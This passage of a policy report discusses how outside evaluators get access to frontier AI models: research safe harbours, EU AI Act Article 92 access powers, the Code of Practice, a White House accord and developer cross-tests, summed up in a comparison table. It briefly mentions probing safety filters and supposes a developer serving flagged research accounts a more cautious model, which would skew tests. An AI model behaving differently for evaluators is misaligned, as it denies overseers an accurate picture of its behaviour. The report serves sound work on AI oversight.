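Each company had a model that the other wanted to test, so both had a reason to agree. METR, Epoch AI and university groups have no flagship model to offer in return. Two competitors may also test each other leniently to avoid retaliation, although either would gain commercially from exposing a serious flaw in the other's product. Cross-tests are therefore useful alongside outside evaluation but can't replace it.

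### Safe harbours

An evaluator who tests a public model needs no special agreement, but the terms of service may forbid the methods a good test requires. A researcher who sends thousands of prompts to find a hidden safeguard could break the bans on reverse engineering and automatic data collection, both of which Longpre and Appel criticise. Even without a lawsuit, the company can end a study by closing the researcher's account.

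A safe harbour would therefore have to rule out bans as well as lawsuits. In return, researchers would follow published rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before making it public. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where participants called for such protection and for more standardised, better coordinated evaluations. In the opening talk, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

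Developers reasonably object that a researcher looking for ways around a safety filter sends much the same prompts as an attacker, and that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Requiring researchers to register beforehand would help, but a strict registration scheme could give developers another way to choose their critics. A neutral body, such as a university or a consortium, could register researchers instead.

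Even if OpenAI promises not to close a researcher's account, it could still class the account as higher risk and make GPT-6 Astra more cautious with it, so the test might not be fair. The rules would need to require the developer to give registered research accounts the ordinary version of the model, or at least to tell researchers when it does not.

Even a generous safe harbour covers only models that the researcher can already use. It would have protected someone testing Claude Fable 5, but would not have given anyone access to Mythos 5. It is also a permission that the developer can change or withdraw.

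### What EU law lets the Commission demand

The European Union's AI Act creates a right of access that does not depend on the developer's consent. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if documents and other information are not enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the board of member states' representatives and may hold discussions with the provider. A provider that refuses a request for access can be fined.

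An implementing regulation sets out how the European Commission obtains access to a model. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission adopts a decision that lists the technical means the provider must supply and the deadline. The means can include an API, internal access, source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't demand the weights for a simple check it could do through an API.

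The decision may also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, which could solve the problem of rate limits. In the earlier illustration, one tester with an endpoint of 500,000 tokens a minute needed 31 days for eight passes through a set of long tasks. If the Commission required ten times that throughput, the same work would take about three days, as long as no single task took longer than that.

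The explicit mention of weights matters because the Act itself refers only to APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, argued in its comments on the draft regulation that naming weights and infrastructure would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may demand. It added that some systemic risks can't be found through an API alone. The draft also included every level of access that a provider's own employees have, which is close to Apollo Research's demand for equal access.

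### Who can use the EU's right of access

The right belongs to the Commission, so METR or a university group cannot invoke it. The Commission may, however, appoint either as independent experts to carry out evaluations. These experts would not need the developer's approval to start work, but they would probably have less freedom to publish than METR has at Anthropic, because they would be working for a regulator under rules that protect confidential information.

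The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces alongside Article 92, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission's power under Article 92 therefore seems not to cover a flagship model that a company is still testing internally, such as the Claude model that Anthropic delayed to January 2027.

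The right of access also does not provide a test of capability. Even with a model's full weights, the AI Office could not tell from a saturated benchmark how capable the model is. It could run deeper diagnostics than outsiders usually can, but it would have to compete with developers for the skilled people needed to run them. By early December 2026, the regulation had been in force for less than four months, too short a time to judge how well the power works.

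### The Code of Practice and the White House accord

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they comply with the AI Act, covers evaluations that developers arrange themselves. Koivula and Tlaie note that it specifies situations in which developers need independent assessments. The code also requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access, which the code describes only in general terms. The access levels AL1 to AL3 are an attempt to define this access more specifically.

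A developer could argue that queries and brief documentation are appropriate for a model that differs little from the last one, while an evaluator looking for hidden behaviour might say that only internal access is appropriate. A Commission decision under Article 92 can settle this for one model, because it lists what the provider must hand over. The Code gives an evaluator a stronger argument in negotiations, but the developer still selects the evaluator.

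The White House accord of September 2026 gives evaluators less to rely on because it is voluntary, and an evaluator whom a developer turns away cannot enforce it. It may still influence companies that want to be seen keeping their word, and OpenAI has linked its embedded assessments to its commitments under the accord. But a company that abandoned its commitments would risk damage to its reputation, not the fine it could face for defying the Commission.

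### Which barriers each arrangement removes

The table shows how far each arrangement would meet the four requirements for an outside evaluator. The entries for the fund, the consortium and safe harbours assume that developers take part.

| Arrangement | Access to the flagship | Matched test | Cost and time | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Every Eval Ever* | Remains a barrier | Partly removed: item results help to estimate difficulty | Partly removed: fewer repeated runs | Remains a barrier |
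| AI Assessment Fund | Remains a barrier | Remains, unless the fund also pays for new tests | Removed for the assessors it selects; deadlines remain | Partly removed: the developer no longer chooses or pays |
| International consortium | Removed for the evaluators it assigns | Partly removed through shared standards | Funding unsettled | Partly removed: reports go through the consortium |
| Government joint testing | Partly removed, mainly for institutes that run the models | Partly removed: members contribute tasks and languages | Partly removed: members share the labour | Joint reports; separate publication not guaranteed |
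| Cross-tests between developers | Removed for the two companies, for public models | Each uses its own tests | Each pays for its own work | Both published, but by agreement |
| Safe harbour | Remains a barrier for restricted models | Remains a barrier | Remains a barrier | Largely removed for public models |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Removed for the Commission and its experts, apparently only once a model is on the market | Remains a barrier | Partly removed: the Commission can set deadlines and throughput | Confidentiality rules apply |
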